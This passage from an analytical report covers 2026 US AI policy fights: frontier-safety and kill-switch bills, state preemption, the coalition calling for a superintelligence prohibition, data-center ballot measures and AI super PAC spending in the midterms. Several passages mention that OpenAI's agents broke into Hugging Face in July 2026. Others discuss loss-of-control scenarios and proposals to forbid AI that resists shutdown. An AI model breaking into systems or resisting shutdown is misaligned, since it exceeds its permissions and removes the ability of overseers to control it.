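After helping to defeat the moratorium, Blackburn drafted her own preemption bill, the Trump America AI Act, which tries to offer every camp something. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the bill would put a duty of care on AI developers and require safeguards for minors who use chatbots. It would also end Section 230, the law that generally protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Her draft suggests that some members of the blocking coalition will accept preemption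 if they get enough in return. But each provision added to win an ally also creates opposition. Large platforms, for example, would fight hard to keep Section 230.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which developed the frontier safety part of the June draft. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

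The new bill kept the audits. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers, according to BillTrack50's summary. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violations could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, which would limit the kind of improvised control the White House exercised over Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

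The bill restricted the states less, barring them from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly left in place general state laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing |
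| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | The same for five years, with some exemptions | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Published safety frameworks, audits, fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas | Audits, incident reports, emergency powers to stop a model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A national minimum |

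Within seven weeks, the offer had improved for almost everyone in the coalition. That supports the case for waiting, but the campaign against the June draft wasn't the only cause. The sponsors had asked for comments and promised changes, and OpenAI's disclosure made emergency powers much easier to defend. In September, OpenAI itself backed the bill's independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported.

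### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a simpler bill on the same day. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). California's SB 1047 had included a similar duty, but SB 53 left it out.

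A proposed House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as a risky model action that the developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). That could cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though nobody died. The FRONTIER Act would set a much higher threshold by requiring an imminent catastrophe.

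The two bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's order the only federal means of stopping a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, while Lieu and Moran's bill would give a similar power to another department. Supporters of a kill switch would have to agree on who may use it and when.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of September. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill switch bill, Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban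 superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three proposals.

Meanwhile, Senate leaders were discussing another trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. This was a large change in position for Cruz, who had offered the states only exemptions in 2025. The negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and by mid-September they had published no text.

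The midterm elections then strengthened the position of those who had waited. Bills that have not passed expire in January, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of the House. On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Carson had complained in June that the draft set a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor.

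If a federal floor required incident reports within 72 hours, that deadline would replace California's usual 15 days, while a state's 24-hour deadline would remain in force. The floor would be harder to apply if a state had tougher audit rules but laxer reporting rules than the federal law, because someone would have to decide whether the state's law as a whole was "more protective". Broadband Breakfast lists that among the unsettled questions.

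The larger difficulty is that floor preemption does little for companies. A lab would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which preemption was supposed to prevent. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill's sponsors promised to replace a patchwork of state standards with uniform national ones. Republicans who joined for that reason may not accept a floor, and Trahan would need some of their votes to reach 60 in the Senate or to override a Trump veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

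## Present-harm advocates and the call to prohibit superintelligence

The coalition that beat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws included both people who fear extinction and people who worry about lost jobs, biased software and chatbots that harm children. Some of them had publicly attacked one another two years earlier. Since October 2025, unions, religious leaders, parents' groups and artists have backed calls to prohibit superintelligence, although some of the best-known AI ethics organizations have not.

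### The pause letter of 2023 and the reply

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, was cited in the letter. Later that month, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on the paper replied that the letter was fearmongering and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. But they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell real media from synthetic.

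Present-harm advocates' best argument was that talk of powerful digital minds hides responsibility. It makes AI sound like a force of nature, when companies choose what to build, whose work to train it on and whom to sell it to. They also had better evidence, because some of the harms they described had already happened, whereas AI has never caused an extinction. In 2020, for example, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. Many on the left also argue that warnings about all-powerful machines advertise the companies' products, and they call such warnings "criti-hype".

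Catastrophic-risk advocates answer that extinction is irreversible, whereas a city can compensate Williams and change its rules. In their view, even a small chance of extinction justifies acting before there is proof, and the lack of past cases is no reassurance if the first would also be the last. They also deny that the two concerns compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025 with survey experiments involving 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but it may not apply to legislators and funders, who have to divide limited time and money.

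Events have since weakened one of the critics' arguments. In its review of research papers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites the objection that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. That objection was reasonable for GPT-4, but it is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urges socialists to take the dangers seriously and to confront them with both labor power and state regulation. Still, a critic can accept that the danger is real and think that wrongful arrests deserve attention first.

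### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who disagree about fundamentals can still make law together. One person wants to protect endangered species because animals have rights, another because ecosystems need them, and a third because they may yield medicines. All three can vote for the same statute. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, because the parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

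Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI two years before the pause letter. They thought it suited urgent problems over which disputes were unlikely to be settled soon. Their examples included limits on military AI and rules against tools that manipulate people. Someone worried about the present might support the rules on manipulation to curb commercial surveillance, while someone worried about the distant future might support them to stop one generation from imposing its values on all later ones.

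They also argued from history that experts have more influence when they act together. Scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete policy goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, whereas a public feud in 2003 split nanotechnology researchers. A few chosen cases make the idea plausible but can't establish a rule.

Stix and Maas saw three dangers in such an agreement. It may break down over a question the parties never discussed. It may cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. The parties may also agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", when they needed a certification scheme with named tests, and so stop arguing without having a policy.

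### How often the two fields engage with each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how far researchers had connected AI ethics and AI safety by July 2025. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The results below exclude the 19 papers without an available full text.

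| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Coexisting | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontational | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total. Only 32 papers were confrontational, 26 of them from the ethics side. Bridging was somewhat more common among safety papers, with 38 compared to 21 among ethics papers.

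These numbers probably exaggerate the divide. A paper on how robots cope with noisy sensors has no reason to discuss hiring discrimination, but it counts as disengaged. The scoring is also uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

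The bridging papers, which engaged with the other field, largely agreed that competition makes developers less careful, but disagreed about whether anyone could enforce cooperation. Of the 38 from the safety side, 13 discussed public oversight with real authority, compared with only one of the 21 from the ethics side. This is surprising, since both camps ask legislators for audits and incident reports.

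### The Statement on Superintelligence

The coalition that formed in October 2025 did not require these researchers to resolve their disagreements. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, asked people to sign one sentence calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, to be lifted only once the two conditions described earlier were met. The introduction to its *Statement on Superintelligence* lists concerns that a signatory might have, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and, last, human extinction. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

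The signatories' own explanations, collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), show that they shared little theory. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", which describes existing products better than superintelligence. Retired Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti also signed. The Future of Life Institute counted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories, but the heads of the leading labs had not signed at the launch.

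Supporters of the call disagreed about what they were asking for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A pause advocate would read "prohibition" more literally. The difference would matter as soon as a lab claimed its safety measures were adequate.

The institute also overstated its public support. Its president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, 5% supported the existing lack of regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Someone who wanted only modest regulation would count toward Tegmark's 95% but might not support a prohibition.

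### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next document covered far more. In January 2026, the institute brought about 90 people to a secret meeting at a New Orleans hotel. Attendees didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to a Verge report reposted by a signatory, the Institute for Family Studies, as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included union representatives, church leaders, Trump supporters and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. The organizers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

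*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on March 4, contains 33 principles. Each group that signed can find something in it.

| Group | Examples of signatories | Principles closest to its concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and catastrophic-risk advocates | ControlAI, Pause AI | Prohibit superintelligence; require an off switch |
| Labor | American Federation of Teachers, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Share the gains broadly; get democratic support before transforming work |
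| Faith | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Protect family and religious community; no legal personhood for AI |
| Child safety | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative | Test chatbots for suicide risk; criminal penalties for some executives |
| Artists | SAG-AFTRA, Professional Audiobook Narrators Association | Label AI-generated content; let people remove personal data from training sets |
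| Populists of right and left | Humans First, Progressive Democrats of America | No bailouts; no exemption from oversight |
| Consumer advocates and antitrust progressives | Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project | No monopolies; no undue company influence over the rules |

Catastrophic-risk advocates gained a lot from the 2026 text. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and would also forbid systems designed to improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, which the 2025 statement did not mention. But the condition for lifting the prohibition differs by one word. The 2025 statement required scientists to agree that development "will be done" safely, while the 2026 text requires them to agree that it "can be done" safely. A lab might meet the later test by showing that a safe method exists, even if nobody could be sure that its rivals would use it.

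AI ethics critics did less well, since none of the 33 principles mentions racial discrimination, facial recognition, the environmental costs of AI or the low-paid workers who label training data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that concerns such as racial disparity and facial recognition distinguished the ethics papers from the safety papers. There may be no clause about discrimination because Steve Bannon and a civil rights lawyer would have struggled to agree on one. The present harms that the principles do cover, such as chatbots that manipulate children, offend both conservatives and progressives.

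This may also help explain why neither the AI Now Institute nor Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute was among the 313 organizations that, along with 908 individuals, had endorsed the declaration by December 5, 2026. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the Signal Foundation, did sign, although in 2023 she had argued that the corporations controlling AI were a greater danger than conscious machines.

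The number of organizations is less impressive than it looks because the list includes duplicates, small businesses and a few entries that appear to be people's names. One of the larger signatories, Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy. Those provisions are the most likely to cost companies money, so elaborating them would be a large part of writing a bill.

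### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On September 15, 2026, the institute brought the coalition to a Washington hotel for a "Pro-Human Assembly". Two parents whose children had killed themselves described the children's earlier conversations with chatbots. The actress Ashley Judd spoke about AI's bias against women, one of the ethics critics' main subjects, which the declaration had left out. Other speakers discussed automated weapons and superintelligence.

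Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risks, and both men attacked the power of AI billionaires. They proposed very different remedies (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*; Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| China | Negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI | Cut China off from American chips and technology first |
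| Who should act | Congress | President Trump |

Bannon and Sanders each had a sensible objection to the other's route. Bannon said legislation would take a long time because the technology was so complicated. Sanders could reply that executive action was also unlikely, because the president had called existential fears a hoax the day before. The two might combine their demands on China by keeping chips from Beijing until it signed a treaty. But a treaty would need inspectors and engineers from both countries to work together, and Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party.

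Unlike the two earlier acts, the assembly produced no joint text. Sanders said he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. The bill's supporters would have to define what they were banning. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that a moratorium on developing AI would make the United States lose the race with China.

### What each side gains and risks

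Catastrophic-risk advocates gain members and stories that voters can follow. The American Federation of Teachers alone has about 1.8 million members, far more than any group founded to prevent extinction. Voters can also understand a parent's account of a child's death without a theory of superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that an attack on a chief executive may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. A single attack is weak evidence for that claim, but frightened people do need lawful ways to act.

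The risk for supporters of a superintelligence ban is that legislators will meet the coalition's easier demands and stop there. Only one of the 33 principles is a prohibition on superintelligence, and in the institute's poll it was slightly less popular than protecting children from manipulative AI (69% to 73%). Supporters of preemption have already tried to divide the coalition this way, by offering to leave state child-safety laws alone. A parents' group that won a good law on chatbots would have little reason to hold out for a superintelligence ban.

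Present-harm groups gain money and attention. According to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, starting in five states. Five days after the declaration, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Neither measure addresses superintelligence, so the institute has worked on its allies' causes as well as its own.

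In return, these groups publicly support a priority that many of their members may not share. A union that doubts superintelligence is possible loses little by agreeing to prohibit it, since banning something impossible would eliminate no jobs. The union loses more if Congress spends its limited time on frontier models and leaves out workplace software.

The call also risks helping the companies. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that heavy spending may explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's interest in a slowdown better than safety does, and they want Congress to use existing laws. A lab short of money does have a motive to spend less on training, but that motive isn't evidence either way about whether the danger is real. Existing laws also did not require OpenAI to tell California about the break-in at Hugging Face.

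### Is AI safety a fight against corporate power?

Some left-wing populists think the two sides have the same opponent and should campaign accordingly. The most direct appeal to catastrophic-risk advocates is *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a November post on LessWrong. The writer managed New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign and advises Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI-industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors, according to Gage.

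The post argues that any rule that substantially reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also reduce the labs' profits. Catastrophic-risk advocates should therefore expect every frontier lab to oppose such a rule, including Anthropic, whose reputation for responsibility, the post suggests, may be branding. Rules against denying people health benefits or putting chatbots in schools would also cut profits, and the post adds that these harms leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe. It recommends that safety advocates borrow the message and tactics of the labor movement and the populist left, which have long experience of fighting corporations.

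The conclusion about the labs is useful even to someone who trusts Anthropic, because a movement that depends on one company's goodwill is in trouble if the company changes its mind. But the premise about profit is too simple. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year from its current models but spends $8 billion running them and $15 billion developing the next one, for a loss of $3 billion. If a law stopped every lab from developing new models, this one would make $12 billion a year for as long as customers were content with the old ones. So Wimbish and Dayen, who suspect the labs of wanting a slowdown for financial reasons, and themayadecline, who expects the labs to resist one, could both be right. A pause might save the labs money this year but cost them a much larger business later.

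Cutting AI companies' profits does not necessarily make AI safer. A tax on AI use could fund payments to displaced workers without restricting the training of dangerous models. Public ownership would not remove the danger either, since a government laboratory could also lose control of a model. Antitrust progressives could consider public ownership a victory, but pause advocates would still want the laboratory to stop developing such models.

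Catastrophic-risk advocates also disagree among themselves about the labs. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate over whether advocates should persuade developers to stop or should keep the most responsible ones in the lead. Advocates who want Anthropic to lead will be reluctant to join a campaign against it.

Others worry that campaigns run by the left could lose Republicans by leading conservatives to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. In October, Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. In reply, garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that a popular cause survives partisan support. Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce Democratic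 criticism because the policy was unpopular, and right-wing users praised Sanders for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras even while insulting him. These examples show that partisan pressure can make a president back down, but a ban on superintelligence would need Republican votes in the Senate, and praise from conservatives on social media is far from enough to secure them.

Some progressives think safety advocates should accept the downsides of allying with the left. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, compares this to chemotherapy, which patients endure because the cancer is worse. On this view, people who believe AI could end humanity should put up with policies they would not otherwise choose. The same reasoning applies to progressives who come to share that fear. They would have to consider a narrow frontier-safety law that overrode some state laws, or an alliance with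 Bannon that did not address discrimination.

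## Opposition to data centers and the 2026 midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and sided against the industry on 40. The same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most Republicans with support from AI-focused campaign groups lost. Tea Party veterans, progressives, environmental groups and people who think AI could kill everyone all oppose data centers. However, Americans have never voted on whether to prohibit superintelligence, and a town can block a data center without changing how any company trains or tests a model.

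### Why people oppose data centers

Electricity bills are the most common complaint. A large data center can use as much power as a small city, so the local utility may have to build new lines and power plants. For example, if the utility spends $400 million on them and the data center's contract covers $300 million, $100 million remains. Splitting that among the utility's 200,000 other customers would add $500 to each customer's bills over the life of the project, or more if the data center closed early.

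Residents also worry about water, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the land the sites take up, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years before the election. On the right, *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer* (DeWeese and Meder) rejects the charge that radical leftists and the Chinese are behind the opposition, and attributes it to residents who see their property values falling and their communities changing.

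Some opponents object to AI itself. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that companies had underestimated public anger at systems "that no one asked for" and that might put people out of work or kill them. Pause advocates have a more specific reason to join the opposition, since labs need data centers to run their chips and a shortage could slow frontier training.

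The industry argues that data centers bring investment, construction work, new infrastructure and property tax revenue, which can pay for a small town's schools. Security hawks add that restrictions help China. After New York halted construction, a White House official told Axios that Democrats wanted to "weaken America's competitive edge over China in the AI race".

The hawks' objection is weak against a single town's ban, because a company can usually build in another American town. It is much stronger against a national halt, which would leave American companies with fewer places to run chips while China kept building. Pause advocates and hawks are allies on chip exports, but they disagree about a national halt because it would reduce America's own compute.

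### New York's moratorium and the local votes

Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year halt in New York was the first statewide moratorium on data centers. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had earlier called for a three-year halt, campaigned for a longer-lasting law in Republican areas upstate. Gay Nicholson, who runs the group Sustainable Finger Lakes, asked the governor not to leave small rural towns "with limited staff and resources" to face the industry alone.

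In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Republicans controlled Congress, so the proposal had little chance of passing.

Local voters could act without waiting for Congress or a governor. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) categorizes the 40 results that went against the industry.

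| Measure | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Ban on large data centers only, or with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
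| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| **Rejected** | | |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a data center company | 1 | Ohio |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to require reviews of certain developments, including data centers.

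Nine of the 40 results were only advisory, and many of the others allowed some construction. Four Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. That is enough power to run roughly 17,000 of Nvidia's H200s, at about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling. A leading lab uses far more chips than that to train a frontier model. Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

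Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project, so the results don't show how every American town would vote. But opposition extends beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

### Humans First and its critics

Humans First, whose May letter asked the government to approve powerful models before release, tried to organize this opposition across party lines. Its chair is Amy Kremer, a Tea Party leader who helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Joe Allen, formerly of Steve Bannon's podcast, helped start the group. But the three organizers who spoke at a Manhattan town hall in March 2026 all had backgrounds on the left, according to Spitfire News, which attended. One of them, Alexander McCoy, the group's left coalition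 director, said the fight had given him "weird bedfellows".

The group asked politicians to refuse money from 11 large AI companies and their major investors. It also organized protests against data centers and lobbied for a Florida bill that would have required children to get a parent's permission to use companion chatbots. Its organizers told the Manhattan audience that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, so the group combined local complaints with the fears of catastrophic-risk advocates.

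Critics on the right called the group a left-wing front. Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion*, reported that it had recruited Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests. David Sacks called it "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", and people familiar with the administration told Axios that the group had no influence in the White House. When liberals brought anti-Trump signs to its protests, its spokesperson, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had grown by converting people.

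Spitfire News, writing from the left, raised different objections. The Florida bill would probably have required adults to prove their age, yet nearly everyone at the town hall said they were worried about mass surveillance. Republicans such as Trump and Governor Ron DeSantis would also enforce any law the coalition passed. Finally, an organizer said that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First. Critics have accused the center of exaggerating extinction risks in ways that suit the largest AI companies, an accusation the center denies.

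The center's role undercuts the group's claim to be grassroots, but it doesn't make the group a front for the labs. The group's pledge rejects money from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the center's director has called for a pause in frontier training. Kremer, who still backs much of Trump's agenda, is also an unlikely leader for the left-wing front that critics on the right describe.

Disagreement among its supporters changed Humans First more than its critics did. It began as a bipartisan coalition, but its organizers concluded that left and right spoke different political languages and split them into separate wings, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* that by October the group had published an "America First AI Policy" with both measures. Many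 of the people in that Manhattan church would have refused to sign it. Left and right could protest at the same site, but to share a platform they also had to agree on immigration and China.

### What the AI campaign groups bought

Most of the election money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a race but may not coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses another tracker, which counted $72.3 million. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups on the accelerationists' side, which wanted light regulation, and $44.4 million came from safety and populist groups.

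| Groups | Main donors | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, with one federal rulebook | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier labs, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
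| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI money a liability for candidates | All 11 campaigns against candidates succeeded |

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, which covers part of Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). The result disappointed both sides, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told the companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

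The industry's groups then became more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

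Safe seats make a political group's record look better than it is. CNBC reported in July that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such figures can mislead, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that inspired the AI groups. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Giving money to a sure winner may buy goodwill, but it doesn't show that the donor can punish an opponent.

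### Money, AI and the Democratic wave

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers.

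But Democrats were winning almost everywhere. They flipped more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate, including one in Kansas, where they had not won a Senate race since 1932. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who also attributes the wins to anger over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Those issues would have hurt Republican candidates whatever they said about AI.

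The Democratic wave explains much of what the AI groups seemed to achieve. Public First supported four winning Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier safety bills, and four losing Republicans. Its one notable Republican success was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The two networks' usual results were reversed in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future supported the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the losing Republican. A candidate's party predicted the result there better than the source of the AI money did.

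The populists' perfect record has the same problem. Their 11 campaigns had ten targets, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. The wave cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is too few to measure the effect of the groups' money. A better test would compare similar districts with and without their ads.

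Public First's losses matter even if its money did not affect them. In July it had started a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A frontier safety law will still need some Republican votes, and the election removed potential Republican allies along with opponents. Some on the right did draw the lesson Public First wanted. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party should put Trump's AI accord into law before 2028.

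### From blocking a building to regulating a model

Newton warns that regulating AI is harder than banning data centers, and that companies can move data centers to other states or countries. Opponents of a site also want its owner to do different things. Many neighbors would be satisfied if the company paid for its own power, recycled its water and installed quieter cooling. A pause advocate would object just as much, because the company could still train the same model there. Rules on frontier models would take years of pressure on Congress, but a town that gets its ban has no further need to campaign.

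Some people do move from one cause to the other. Kremer became interested in AI after hearing about protests against data centers in 2024, and by 2026 her coalition was arguing with Sacks about how to regulate models' hacking abilities. But she had help from an organization incubated by the Center for AI Safety, and most residents who object to a substation have no such group to introduce them to frontier safety. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that organizers would have to broaden the campaign beyond data centers to jobs, monopoly and the industry's influence over government. Their list leaves out catastrophic risk, so even a successful national movement might not ask for tests of frontier models.

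The election still improved the prospects for such tests, because the Democrats who won control of Congress had promised to stand up to AI companies. Shakeel Hashim of the AI publication Transformer predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. But many of the winners had also promised local control. Andrews said in her victory speech that residents should make the decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). A senator who won on that message would find it awkward to vote for a law like the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in return for suspending some state laws.

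## What accelerationists and catastrophic-risk advocates both believe about superintelligence

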